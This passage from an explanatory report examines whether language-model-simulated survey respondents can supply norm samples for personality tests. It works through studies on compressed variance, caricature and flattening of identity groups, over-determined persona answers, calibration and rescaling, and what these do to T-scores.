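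Generating more respondents narrowed the gap only slowly. With 10,000 per group instead of 100, three open-weight models still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey. If the trend continued, they would need at least 500,000 respondents per group to reduce the gap to 1. This weakens the argument that simulation makes large norm samples cheap, since passing EFPA's mark of 1,000 respondents doesn't show which people are missing.

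The models failed in different ways. Some, including Llama 3.3 70B, produced respondents close to typical people but did not represent unusual ones. In a norm sample, this would probably distort the highest and lowest percentiles most. On ANES, other models produced respondents whose combinations of answers were unlike those of any real person in the sample.

A norm for a single trait only requires a simulated sample to have the right distribution of scores on that trait. The sample could miss many combinations of political and religious views and still have the right distribution of extraversion scores. Whole profiles matter when a tester wants to know how rare a combination of traits is, such as high agreeableness with high anxiety.

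### Where simulated answers come close

Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, describes a 2026 *Nature* study by Ashokkumar and colleagues that covered 70 US experiments with almost 120,000 participants. GPT-4 received descriptions of hypothetical participants and estimated how they would respond under different conditions. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real results, but Bickley warns against treating simulated respondents as a direct substitute for people. Norms call for further caution because an experiment's result is usually a difference between two averages. A model could predict that difference well while getting both averages wrong by the same amount, and without reproducing the spread around either.

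Simulations also do fairly well on questions that pollsters ask constantly. Verasight's four-point error on Trump approval was only slightly larger than the expected difference between two ordinary surveys, but its simulation failed on less familiar questions. This is probably because a model's training text contains many reports of what Americans think of their president and how Democrats and Republicans vote. That could also explain why GPT-3 succeeded with party supporters but failed with independents, whose views are harder to infer from a label.

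Simulated respondents also match real people more often when most people give the same answer. If 90% of people choose one answer, a model that always picks it will be right 90% of the time. But a personality test has to distinguish people from one another, so test developers usually drop questions that almost everyone answers the same way.

Personality tests have the advantage that the items and average scores of the best-known questionnaires have been public for years, so a model may have learned roughly what people score on them. Peng and colleagues consider this a weakness of earlier digital-twin studies, which used well-known surveys and experiments that the models might have seen in training. A developer who only wants accurate norms might not mind, but those questionnaires already have published human norms, and success on them would be poor evidence that the method works for a new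 one.

### Personality questionnaires

*Do participant-matched LLM personas approximate human survey data?* (Stojanov, 2026) is the most direct test across a wide range of psychological scales. In the study, 177 people completed a questionnaire measuring 91 constructs. GPT-4o then answered as each participant twice, once given only the person's demographic details and once also given their Big Five scores. Stojanov compared people with their personas on the average and spread of each construct, the distance between each person and their persona, the shape of each person's profile across constructs, and the correlation between people and personas on each construct.

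The personas approximated some of the patterns in the human averages, but reproduced individual differences only modestly. Adding the Big Five scores brought the averages slightly closer to the human ones and made each persona slightly more like its human counterpart. The largest effect was on the spread of scores, which had been too narrow and became much closer to the human spread. This is encouraging, but a developer who already has people's Big Five scores could at most use them to simulate norms for other traits.

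Individual errors fell mainly when Stojanov averaged several runs of the same persona. This could make a norm sample worse, because averaging removes random variation between runs and so narrows the spread across personas, while the standard deviation of human scores still includes that kind of error.

Park and colleagues' results look considerably better. Their participants completed a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, a broad social survey and a two-hour interview with an AI. The model was not given a participant's other answers in the same category when predicting an answer to the Big Five questionnaire. Its answers correlated with the real ones at 0.73 when it was given only demographic facts, and at 0.86 when the interviews and surveys were added. When participants retook the test two weeks later, their answers correlated with their original ones at 0.95.

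These correlations are hard to compare with the 0.2 for digital twins. Peng and colleagues point out that an earlier version of Park's work calculated correlations across questions for each participant, whereas they calculated them across participants for each question. Correlating across questions can give a high figure even when a model's predictions don't distinguish one person from another. Most people agree more readily that they are reliable than that they are rude, so a model that predicted the same typical answers for everyone would still correlate well with each of them. If Park's Big Five figures were also calculated across questions, the 0.73 for demographic personas may largely reflect what people have in common.

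Park and colleagues also measured how far whole samples differed from the human data, which is more relevant to norms. Personas based on both interviews and surveys had 50% less error in averages and 49% less error in answer distributions than demographic personas. Fine-tuning a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions reduced the distortions they measured further, by a median of 69%.

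Better personas therefore produce better samples, but they require a lot of human data. Interviewing a thousand people for two hours each takes far more work than giving them a 44-item questionnaire. The effort makes more sense if developers can reuse the personas for later tests that the participants never took, but they would still have to check each new set of norms against some human answers. If they gave the new test to 200 of the original participants for this check, they would already have the minimum sample size that EFPA accepts for human norms.

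## Why do simulated respondents differ too little, and what does that do to a score?

The simulated thermometer ratings in Bisbee and colleagues' study and the answers from Stojanov's demographic personas both varied less than the answers of the people they stood for. This distorts T-scores, because they are calculated using the norm sample's standard deviation.

### How much narrower the answers are

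*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) reports one of the largest shortfalls in spread. GPT-5.4 answered as each of 2,012 Singaporeans who had taken part in the World Values Survey, 30 times per persona. Each persona listed 14 facts about the person, such as age, religion, education and job. Across 27 items on immigration and ethics, the simulated standard deviation was on average 24% of the human one, and it was smaller on every item.

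The simulated SD was zero on eight of the items. Nearly every simulated respondent said, for example, that theft, bribery and benefit fraud are never justifiable. Most real Singaporeans also reject theft, but they disagree about benefit fraud, with an SD of 2.2 on a ten-point scale. Excluding these eight items would raise the average to about 34%. The simulation did best on the homosexuality item, where it kept 70% of the human SD.

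Lam and colleagues ran the study twice, once with the questions split into small blocks, each with a fresh prompt, and once with all the questions in a single prompt. The simulated respondents' SD was 24% of the human SD with small blocks and 23% with the single prompt, so this choice made almost no difference to the spread.

These are single opinion items, and personality scales seem to be less compressed. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview*, compared seven models with 1,559 people on the 60-item BFI-2. They used three kinds of persona: PersonaChat self-descriptions, the trait adjectives that Serapio-García and colleagues had used, and transcripts of interviews with real people. The SDs for GPT-4o were:

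| Trait | Humans | PersonaChat | Trait adjectives | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Agreeableness | 0.69 | 0.51 | 1.11 | 0.62 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.80 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Neuroticism | 1.02 | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Openness | 0.76 | 0.58 | 1.03 | 0.73 |

On average, the simulated SD was 64% of the human SD for PersonaChat characters, 82% for interview personas and 123% for trait adjectives. The SDs also varied by model. With PersonaChat characters, Llama3-70B's trait SDs differed from the human ones by an average of 0.06, compared with 0.48 for Llama3-8B.

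In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) found similar compression on a wider range of questions. They reanalysed four public datasets, including Peng and colleagues' digital twins, and divided the simulated SD by the human SD for each item. The median ratio was 0.63 for the twins, and 0.58 and 0.49 in two other datasets. In the fourth it was 0.99, but that figure comes from GPT-3's answers to four political items.

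### What a narrow spread does to a T-score

Suppose the human SD on a trait is 0.7, and simulated respondents have the same mean but only 24% of the spread, an SD of 0.168. The 24% is Lam and colleagues' figure for opinion items, and the rest of the example is invented. A default persona scores 0.35 points above the mean:

Human norms: T = 50 + 10 × 0.35 / 0.7 = 55

Simulated norms: T = 50 + 10 × 0.35 / 0.168 = 71

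If scores follow a bell curve, the first result puts the default persona at the 69th percentile and the second puts it at the 98th, so an assistant that is only slightly more agreeable than average would look extremely agreeable.

When the two means are equal, a T-score on human norms converts to one on simulated norms by a simple rule, where c is the simulated SD as a share of the human SD:

T on simulated norms = 50 + (T on human norms − 50) / c

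The table applies the rule to the shares found for interviews, PersonaChat characters and the Singapore items. Its last column gives the percentage of real people who would get a T-score above 65 against the simulated norms.

| Share of human SD kept | Human T = 55 becomes | Human T = 60 becomes | People above T = 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55 | 60 | 7% |
| 82% | 56 | 62 | 11% |
| 64% | 58 | 66 | 17% |
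| 24% | 71 | 92 | 36% |

If simulated respondents show 82% of the human spread, the error is negligible next to the other uncertainties in a personality score. At 64%, the error starts to change how a reader would describe the model, and at 24%, the T-scores are useless as estimates of T-scores based on human norms.

Too little spread also magnifies any error in the mean. The twins' average error of 3.5 T-score points grows to about 5.6 when scores are calculated with their SD, which is 63% of the human one. In the Singapore data, the average error was 0.40 human SDs and the simulated SD was 24% of the human one, so the error would come to about 17 points. Someone with an average human score could then get a T-score of 67 or 33 instead of 50.

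These are errors only if the simulated respondents represent people. If they represent the range of characters the model can play, T = 71 correctly describes a default persona that is unusual among them.

### Why item spread and scale spread differ

Most published figures on compression, including the 24%, describe single items. A scale's SD also depends on how strongly its items correlate, so the scale may be more or less compressed than its items.

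The earlier ten-item scale has an SD of 0.61 among people. The table assumes that each item has an SD of only 0.5 among simulated respondents, instead of 1. It shows how the scale's SD then depends on the correlation between items, and what T-score a default persona gets if it is 0.3 points above the mean. All figures are invented.

| Respondents | Item SD | Correlation between items | Scale SD | T-score |
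|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.61 | 55 |
| Simulated, unrelated answers | 0.5 | 0 | 0.16 | 69 |
| Simulated, human-like correlation | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 60 |
| Simulated, very consistent answers | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 57 |

In the last row, halving the spread of the items reduces the spread of the scale by only a quarter. A persona that is a little above average on every item ends up clearly above average on the scale, whereas unrelated deviations on different items cancel out.

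The same thing happens in Wang and colleagues' data. Each BFI-2 trait has 12 items, so we can rearrange the formula for a scale's SD to estimate the average correlation between a trait's items from the GPT-4o figures. The estimate is only approximate because it uses SDs averaged over all items and all five traits.

| Respondents | Average item SD | Average trait SD | Implied correlation between items |
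|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.20 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| PersonaChat | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Interviews | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Trait adjectives | 1.24 | 1.01 | 0.64 |

When personas are prompted with trait adjectives, their answers to individual items vary about as much as people's do, but their trait scores vary too much. A persona described as extremely talkative and energetic tends to agree with every extraverted statement, while real extraverts disagree with some. The interview personas' answers are also more consistent than people's, so they lose 28% of the spread on items but only 18% on traits. Part of their advantage over PersonaChat characters therefore comes from this excess consistency, which partly offsets the low spread on items.

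A developer can't work out from the 24% how compressed a scale made of the Singapore items would be, because that also depends on how closely the answers are related to one another. Simulated answers about immigration were less closely related than real ones, which would compress a scale further, while those about ethics were slightly more closely related, which would compress it less. The developer has to compare simulated and real scale scores directly.

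### Why the answers bunch together

Researchers have proposed three main causes. They can operate together, and no study has separated how much each contributes to a personality norm.

Companies train base models further to answer as people want an assistant to. *User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026) argues that this training suppresses the variety a simulation needs, and that many reported failures come from asking an assistant to play a person. In Kang's experiments, base models reproduced the diversity of human conversation better than the assistant versions did. This supports the argument, but the result is about conversation rather than questionnaire answers, and more varied wording does not necessarily mean more varied trait scores.

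Some personality items show the pattern one would expect from a model trained to be pleasant. Nearly all of GPT-4o's PersonaChat characters disagreed with "feels little sympathy for others", so their SD on that item was only 0.60, compared with 1.45 for people. But the personas with trait adjectives had an SD of 1.52 on the same item, so the model can give unsympathetic answers if the prompt calls for them. It seems to treat a character as kind when the description is only about pets and hobbies.

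Simulated respondents can differ too little because the developer records only each persona's most likely answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives every persona a 30% chance of answering 3, a 50% chance of answering 4 and a 20% chance of answering 5. Drawing answers at random with these probabilities produces a standard deviation of 0.7. If the developer records only the most likely answer, every persona answers 4 and the standard deviation is zero.

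Wang and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which has nearly the same effect and may explain some of the compression in their results. The temperature setting can't explain the Singapore result, because Lam and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1. If a model is almost certain of one answer, sampling will also produce that answer almost every time.

Sampling also adds less spread to scale scores than to item scores. If all personas have the probabilities in the example and answer ten items independently, the SD of their scale scores is only 0.7 / √10, or 0.22. These differences are due to chance, since no persona is more inclined than another to score high.

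**Uninformative personas.** Age and education say little about how anxious someone is. A model that makes the best possible guess from such facts will give similar answers for everyone, even if it has no bias at all. If the facts explain a share R² of the variance in people's scores, and the model always gives the average score of people who match them, then

SD of the guesses = R × human SD

Ahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which persona variables explained less than 10% of the variance in people's answers on many tasks. If the variables explained exactly 10%, the best guesses based on them would have an SD √0.10, or 32%, as large as the human SD. For the SD to fall to 24% of the human value, as it did in Singapore, the variables would have to explain about 6%. The calculation shows that severe compression is possible without any flaw in training, though it doesn't prove that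 this explains the Singapore result.

The exception in the Singapore data fits this explanation. Lam and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 identified homosexuality as a topic that divides Singaporeans. The personas also included age and religion, which probably predict opinions on that topic much better than opinions on theft.

### What richer personas recover

If missing information is the problem, longer descriptions should help. Ahn and colleagues tested this by splitting people's answers into parts and checking which parts a model could reproduce.

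They first subtracted the average human answer to each item, which leaves each person's deviation. If the average answer is 3.2 and someone answers 5, the deviation is 1.8. They then used Twin-2K-500, a dataset in which about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, roughly four weeks apart. The repeated answers let them separate the stable part of a deviation from the part that changes between occasions, which they call noise. They split the stable part into a person's general tendency to answer high or low and that person's particular reactions to individual questions.

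| Part of the variance in deviations | Share | How much of it the model recovered |
|---|---|---|
| General tendency of the person | 6.4% | about a third |
| Reactions to particular questions | 54.8% | about a tenth |
| Noise | 38.8% | none expected |

So the model, GPT-4.1-mini, missed most of what is stable about people. The part it missed was predictable in principle, because people's own answers from four weeks earlier recovered 58% of their reactions to particular questions.

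The personality differences that norms describe are probably mostly differences in these particular reactions. An extravert agrees with some statements in a mixed survey and rejects others, rather than answering every question with a high number. However, the 49 items in this analysis were not a personality test. Twenty were about policies, and most of the rest came from experiments. On a single trait scale, the balance between a general tendency and particular reactions would be different.

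For the digital twins, the researchers gave the same model different amounts of information about each person and measured the squared correlation between its predicted deviations and the real ones. With no information about the person, the figure was 0.1%. It rose to 2.2% with demographic facts, 2.5% with a summary of the person's psychological profile and 4.4% with the full record of earlier answers, about 2,100 tokens of text. Four other models given the full record, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 2.2% and 3.4%.

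The relevance of a persona's information seems to matter more than its length. In Twin-2K-500, the model recovered 13.4 percentage points of the variance on questions about which policies people supported, but 0.4 points on items from outside the policy task. People's particular reactions were about equally stable on both. Ahn and colleagues can't tell whether the personas lacked relevant information for the non-policy items or the model failed to use it.

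Most of the differences between the twins are unrelated to how the real people differed. A squared correlation of 4.4% corresponds to a correlation of 0.21, so best guesses that accurate would have about 21% of the human SD, whereas the twins had 63%. A norm can still work with such unrelated differences, but nothing ensures that they will produce the human SD on another test.

### Can the spread be repaired?

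Wang and colleagues developed a structured interview of 32 open questions to bring out personality, such as one asking about a moment when the person felt inspired by art. They collected answers from 357 people, who took 34 minutes on average, and put each transcript into a prompt. The spread among the simulated respondents was closer to the human spread than with PersonaChat, and it was not exaggerated as it was with trait adjectives.

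The averages were less accurate. On openness, the simulated SD was 0.73, close to the human SD of 0.76, but the simulated mean was 3.14 instead of 3.97. Against the simulated norms, a default persona with exactly the average human score would get a T-score of 61. The interviewees were not in the human comparison sample, so some of this gap could be a real difference between groups. But GPT-4o's openness scores also differed from the interviewees' own scores by 0.80 on average, so most of the gap probably comes from the model.

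Like Park and colleagues' interviews, the method depends on human data. These interviewees filled in the BFI-2 in the same study, so their answers could have supplied human norms directly.

Interviews don't make every model's answers more varied. *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used interviews with 19 staff of after-school programmes to simulate their survey answers about why they exercise. The interviews increased the variance for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but Gemini 2.0 Flash varied more when it received only demographic facts. Variance stayed well below the human level in all 24 combinations of model, prompt and temperature, although the human variance is itself uncertain with only 19 people.

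Kang's alternative to interviews is to have a base model write long first-person life stories in response to an open request such as "Tell me about yourself". The researcher selects a set of stories whose demographics match the target population, and the model then answers a survey as the author of each one. On Pew Research Center opinion polls, this method came closer to the human distribution of answers than earlier persona methods did.

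This is the most promising option for a developer who has no human transcripts, because it addresses both training and thin personas. However, the evidence is about opinions and doesn't establish that trait scores would have the right SD. Another, practical obstacle is that companies generally don't offer the public the base versions of their leading closed models.

Raising the temperature τ makes unlikely answers more common, because it replaces each answer's probability p with one proportional to p^(1/τ). It usually also pulls the average towards the middle of the scale, as Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues point out in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026).

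In an invented example, a persona gives the answers 1 to 5 with probabilities of 1%, 4%, 15%, 50% and 30%, so its mean is 4.04 and its SD is 0.84. Raising the temperature to 2 increases the SD to 1.13 but lowers the mean to 3.72. If every persona changed this way, the norm mean would fall by about a third of a point, and the default persona would seem more agreeable than before.

Zhang and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.5 gave more variance than zero, but higher settings such as 0.7 produced rambling text instead of usable answers. Reading the answer probabilities directly, as Abels and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

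**Calibration.** Abels and colleagues keep the wider spread but correct the mean. They multiply each probability by a second factor that depends on the answer's value r:

new probability ∝ p^(1/τ) × e^(βr)

They choose β so that the mean returns to its original value. In the example, a β of about 0.28 brings the mean back to 4.04 and leaves the SD at 0.99, still larger than the original 0.84.

The right temperature depends on how much people vary. For each survey question, Abels and colleagues estimated the temperature from human answers to all the other questions, which brought the simulated spread much closer to the human spread. A test developer could similarly tune the calibration on a questionnaire that has human norms and apply it to a new one. But the method adjusts each question separately, so it doesn't make answers to different questions correlate as they do among people. The SD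 of a scale could therefore still be wrong.

**Rescaling.** The simplest repair is to stretch the simulated scores until their SD equals the human SD. This gives the same T-scores as keeping the simulated mean and dividing by the human SD:

T = 50 + 10 × (X − simulated mean) / human SD

Rescaling corrects the invented default persona's T score from 71 to 55, because that example assumed equal means. It doesn't fix a wrong mean, and it can't increase an SD of zero.

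Stretching the twins' scores doesn't correct the shape of the distribution either, and percentiles depend on that shape. Ahn and colleagues tested whether the twins' answers were a shrunken copy of the human ones. They compressed the human answers to the twins' mean and SD, then compared each item's skewness, or lopsidedness, with that of the original human answers. The correlation was 0.75 for the compressed human answers but only 0.40 for the twins' answers. Stretched twin scores would therefore have the right SD but put too many people in some parts of the scale and too few in others.

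Fine-tuning on human answers can fail in a similar way. Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, and Ahn and colleagues found that this raised the median spread from 63% to 93% of the human SD. But the average error in the item means grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale (20.3 points is equivalent to about 0.8 on a five-point scale). The fine-tuned model would therefore look like a much better source of norms than it is if it were judged by its spread alone.

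Rescaling also needs the human data that the simulation was meant to replace. If scores follow a bell curve, the standard error of an SD is about SD / √(2n), so a developer could estimate the SD to within roughly 10% from 50 people. But the same 50 people would also give the mean, with a standard error of 0.14 SD, or 1.4 T-score points. That is considerably more accurate than the twins' average error of 0.35 SD, so the developer would do better to use the human mean as well and leave out the simulated respondents.

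## Do personas answer as individuals or as stereotypes?

A simulated norm sample can have a reasonable total SD but too much variation between labels, such as "nurse" or "conservative", and too little within them. Real people who share a label differ a great deal from one another, whereas simulated respondents may differ mainly in their labels. Caricature means exaggerating whatever a persona's label suggests, as when a conservative persona brings politics into an answer about gardening. Flattening means losing the differences among people who share a label.

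### How a normal-looking SD can hide stereotypes

Caricature increases the variance between groups, and flattening reduces the variance within them. By the law of total variance, the total is the sum of these two parts, so the effects can cancel out and the total may change little.

| | Humans | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between groups | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Variance within groups | 0.45 | 0.05 |
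| Total variance | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Total SD | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| SD within a group | 0.67 | 0.22 |

The simulated respondents keep 77% of the human SD, which looks tolerable. But suppose the developer publishes separate norms for each group, and someone scores 0.3 points above their own group's mean:

Human group norms: z = 0.3 / 0.67 = 0.45

Simulated group norms: z = 0.3 / 0.22 = 1.34

The same person has a T-score of 54 when compared with real group members and 63 when compared with simulated ones. If scores within each group follow a bell curve, that person is at the 67th percentile of the real group and the 91st percentile of the simulated group.

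Assuming two groups of equal size, the group means are 0.45 points apart among humans and one point apart among simulated respondents. About a quarter of the humans in the lower-scoring group score above the mean of the higher-scoring group, while practically none of the simulated respondents do.

Group norms are relevant when a company deploys a model as, say, a nursing assistant and wants to know how the model's agreeableness compares with that of nurses. They may seem irrelevant to a default persona, which usually has no age or occupation.

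### Early evidence of caricature and flattening

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) developed a measure of caricature in free text. They had GPT-4 write forum comments and interview answers as 15 personas, including an unspecified "person", with 100 texts for each combination of persona and topic. They first trained a classifier to distinguish each persona's texts from those of the unspecified person. If the classifier couldn't tell them apart, they did not count the persona as a caricature.

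The second step measures exaggeration. Cheng and colleagues calculated how much closer a text is to the persona's typical language than to the language of the topic. If s is this value for the text being tested, then

exaggeration = (s − s_person) / (s_persona − s_person)

Here s_person is the value for an unspecified person writing about the topic, and s_persona is the value for the persona writing with no topic. A result of 0 means the persona discusses the topic as an unspecified person would, and 1 means the label dominates its text as much as it does when there is no topic.

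In the interviews, the classifier's average accuracy was above 95% for every persona. Exaggeration was highest for non-binary, Hispanic, Middle Eastern, conservative and 80-year-old personas. When the topic was computers and electronics, for example, the non-binary persona wrote mainly about identity. In the forum comments, broad topics such as health produced more exaggeration than specific ones. If questionnaires work the same way, a general statement such as "I am the life of the party" may produce caricature. The measure can't test this with ratings from 1 to 5 because it needs free text.

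A low exaggeration score doesn't rule out stereotypes either. The "woman" persona scored low, but some of its comments were about housework, including one praising a new vacuum cleaner.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compares four models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with 3,200 human participants. The study covers 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability, and the participants were real members of these groups. The models answered the same open questions as the participants, with 100 answers for each identity and question.

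On nearly every measure, the models' answers varied less than those of real group members. When Wang and colleagues converted the answers to a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five points. Answers from Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, which was trained on data without the moralising answers typical of assistants, also varied little. This suggests that training a model to behave as an assistant is not the only cause. The researchers attribute the lack of variety to a more basic feature of training, which rewards a model for predicting the most likely text.

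Raising the temperature to 1.4 made GPT-4 start writing nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's did.

The study also compared the models' answers with those of people imitating a group they didn't belong to. When asked what it is like to be a member of their group, White personas answered more like the imitators than like real White people in 23 of 24 comparisons (four models on six measures of similarity). The same was true in 18 comparisons for personas with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary personas. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it wrote about not being able to see the crowds at the border. Online text rarely states its author's identity, so a model may learn about a group largely from what others write about it. Using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" often brought the answers closer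 to those of real group members, but some difference remained.

### Answers that follow the persona too closely

These experiments used models from 2023 and open-ended questions. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, provide newer evidence from rating scales. They built 14,000 personas, each based on one participant in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 facts: the person's country, nine details such as age and health, and how important they considered each of 21 values, such as following rules or caring for nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions that the real person had also answered.

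The researchers used the 31 facts to predict the answers of both the people and the models. They found that the facts in a persona determine a simulated answer much more strongly than the same facts determine a real person's answer, and they call this over-determination. The table gives averages over the 15 questions, with the human variance on each question set to 1.

| Variance in answers | Humans | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
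|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the persona's facts | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not explained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

This is a real case like the invented example, but with detailed profiles instead of groups. Taking square roots gives a total SD that is 93% of the human one for Gemini and 78% for GPT-5-mini. Among respondents with the same profile, the SD is only 56% of the human one for Gemini and 43% for GPT-5-mini.

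Suppose a person's answer is one SD above what is typical for people with the same profile, which is a T-score of 60. Even if the models got the typical answer right, that person would score 68 against Gemini's simulated respondents with the same profile and 73 against GPT-5-mini's. Someone one SD above the average of the whole human sample would score 61 or 63 against the whole simulated samples, depending on the model. These figures are for single attitude questions, not personality scales.

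Over-determination can occur without variance compression. Gemini's answers varied more than people's on six of the 15 questions. On whether children should learn obedience, the variance explained by the persona was about 1.2 times the total human variance for both Gemini and GPT-5-mini. A single fact, how much the person valued following rules, accounted for about two-thirds of GPT-5-mini's explained variance.

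Suchecki and Florès repeatedly found that a model relies on the fact whose meaning is closest to the question. Less obvious facts matter more in people's answers. Country accounted for about a third of the predictable variance in human answers, but only 9% of that in GPT-5-mini's.

Personality tests seem especially vulnerable to this, because describing a persona as "usually very shy" nearly dictates its answers to several extraversion items. The same effect may also explain why GPT-4o's trait scores varied more than people's when its personas were described with trait adjectives.

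People sometimes answer carelessly or change their minds, and this noise could make their answers harder to predict than GPT-5-mini's. The researchers calculated that, to explain the whole gap, noise would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variance in human answers to a typical question, far more than is usually assumed for a survey.

Asking the personas the same questions repeatedly doesn't restore the missing variation between individuals. When 1,000 of the personas answered three times each, the variance between GPT-5-mini's runs was only 12% of the variance that the 31 facts leave unexplained among people. Removing facts didn't restore the variation either. Without the three most influential facts for each question, the persona explained about half as much variance, but the answers became more uniform: the share giving the most common answer rose from 45% to 55%.

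Some differences between personas reflect real differences between people. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the answers predicted for real people with the same profile, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answers. Much of the remaining variation seems to follow the models' stereotypes of such people. This fits Ratto's finding that models exaggerate some group differences and understate others, since a stereotype can be wrong in either direction.

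Chulvi, Ángel Gonzalez and colleagues (*Beyond words*, 2026) similarly conclude that GPT-4o has "implicit theories" of how people with given characteristics would answer questions about needs and values. It applied them fairly consistently even to a newly developed scale, so it wasn't only repeating published results. This consistency is somewhat useful to a developer with a new questionnaire, but a norm sample also needs people who don't fit the stereotypes, such as shy salespeople and disorganised accountants.

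### When a model writes the personas

The 31 facts at least came from real people. When a model writes the personas itself, its assumptions also determine who is in the sample.

*The Personality Trap* tested this with 826 completed 24-item Eysenck questionnaires, which measure extraversion, neuroticism and psychoticism (a tendency to be aggressive, antisocial and unconventional, not psychosis). Five models wrote a persona to match each set of answers, including details such as gender, sexual orientation and politics. The researchers then changed the answers to give every persona the highest possible psychoticism score and had the models write the personas again.

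The share of GPT-4o's personas who were LGBTQ+ rose from 30% with the original answers to 94% with maximum psychoticism. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it rose from 3% to 99%. The authors know of no research linking psychoticism to being LGBTQ+. The models may have been responding to unconventionality, since the psychoticism items include preferring to go one's own way and thinking marriage old-fashioned. Even so, the results link a minority identity to an antisocial trait. The other three models showed little or no such change, though the share of men among Llama 3.1 70B's personas rose from 78% to 94%.

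This could badly distort group norms. Suppose a developer combines equal numbers of GPT-4o's original and high-psychoticism personas to get a wide range of characters. About 76% of the LGBTQ+ personas would then come from the high-psychoticism half, compared with 8% of the heterosexual ones. People scored against the LGBTQ+ norms would look unusually kind and law-abiding.

Writing the personas also affected the spread of trait scores. When GPT-4o's original personas took a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, their SD was 1.49 on extraversion and 0.23 on agreeableness. Human SDs are around 0.7 to 0.9, so the personas varied far too much on extraversion and far too little on agreeableness. A default persona 0.35 points above the sample mean on both traits would score T = 52 on extraversion and T = 65 on agreeableness.

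The 826 sets of answers came from university students that GPT-4o had simulated in earlier research, not from real people. Most of these simulated students were already strongly introverted or strongly extraverted on the Eysenck questionnaire. But on the Big Five questionnaire, their extraversion SD was only 0.71, about half that of the personas GPT-4o wrote from their answers.

Adding more detail can make model-written personas less accurate. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used six open models to generate about one million personas of four types. The simplest contained only census facts (age, sex, race and state). The second added details such as income and occupation, and the third added subjective ones such as political views and Big Five scores. The fourth was a free-form biography.

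In simulations of the 2024 US presidential election with Llama 3.1 70B, the census personas came closest to the real result. The vote moved further left as the model wrote more of the persona's details, and personas with biographies gave every state to the Democrats. The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020, although the training data probably included those results. On questions without a known correct answer, personas with more model-written detail were also more likely to prefer *La La Land* to *Transformers* and an expensive green car to a cheaper car.

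Li and colleagues found a likely cause in the biographies, which used more positive language than the shorter personas. Words such as "love", "proud" and "community" were common, and hardship was largely missing. The researchers did not give the personas a personality test, but a norm sample of such cheerful personas would probably score high on agreeableness and low on negative emotionality. Compared with that sample, a default persona with average human scores would look disagreeable and anxious.

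Interviews with real people, by contrast, generally made simulated answers more accurate. A model that invents the extra detail mostly adds its own assumptions.

### Are stereotypes acceptable in a map of characters?

Stereotypes may not matter if the norm is meant to represent the characters a model can play. An exaggerated pessimist represents real pessimists poorly, but it is still one of those characters, and extreme characters help to show the model's range. Wang and colleagues also consider personas more justifiable when the aim is to get a wide range of answers rather than to replace people.

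One study tested which personas give the widest range of answers. Each model produced 99 answers to questions such as how to respond to a friend who is moving to a new planet. For three of the four models, the range was widest with random personas written by crowdworkers, such as the owner of a cat named George. All four models reached their widest range without labels such as race, gender or age, so a developer can map the characters a model can play without relying on demographic stereotypes.

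But a T-score also depends on the mix of characters. The mix matters more with stereotyped personas because respondents with the same label barely differ, so the mix of labels determines most of the norm. In the invented example, if 80% of the respondents come from the higher-scoring group instead of 50%, the T-score of a default persona 0.3 points above the original overall mean falls from 54 to 52 on the human norms and from 55 to 50 on the simulated norms.

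Researchers often don't justify their mix of personas. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 papers that used personas with language models. Of these, 35% discussed whether their personas were representative, and 43% targeted a general population without specifying it further. A third reused existing datasets such as PersonaChat unchanged. A norm based on PersonaChat reflects what its crowdworkers chose to write about themselves or their characters.

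Letting the model choose the personas doesn't give a neutral sample either. From the same 826 sets of answers, GPT-3.5 wrote personas that were 91% women, while Llama 3.2 3B wrote only men. A developer could accurately describe the result as a comparison with a particular set of characters, and publish the full list of them.

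## Does the test measure the same traits in simulated respondents?

A published list of personas shows who is in a norm sample, but not whether the questionnaire measures agreeableness in them. A T-score for agreeableness only makes sense if the items on that scale correlate with each other in the norm sample, as they do among people. If they don't, a developer can still calculate a mean and an SD, but these describe a mixture of other things.

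### How items form a trait

People who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves outgoing, and neither answer says much about how tidy they are. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding such clusters. It treats each answer as partly the result of an underlying trait, or factor:

x = τ + λW + ε

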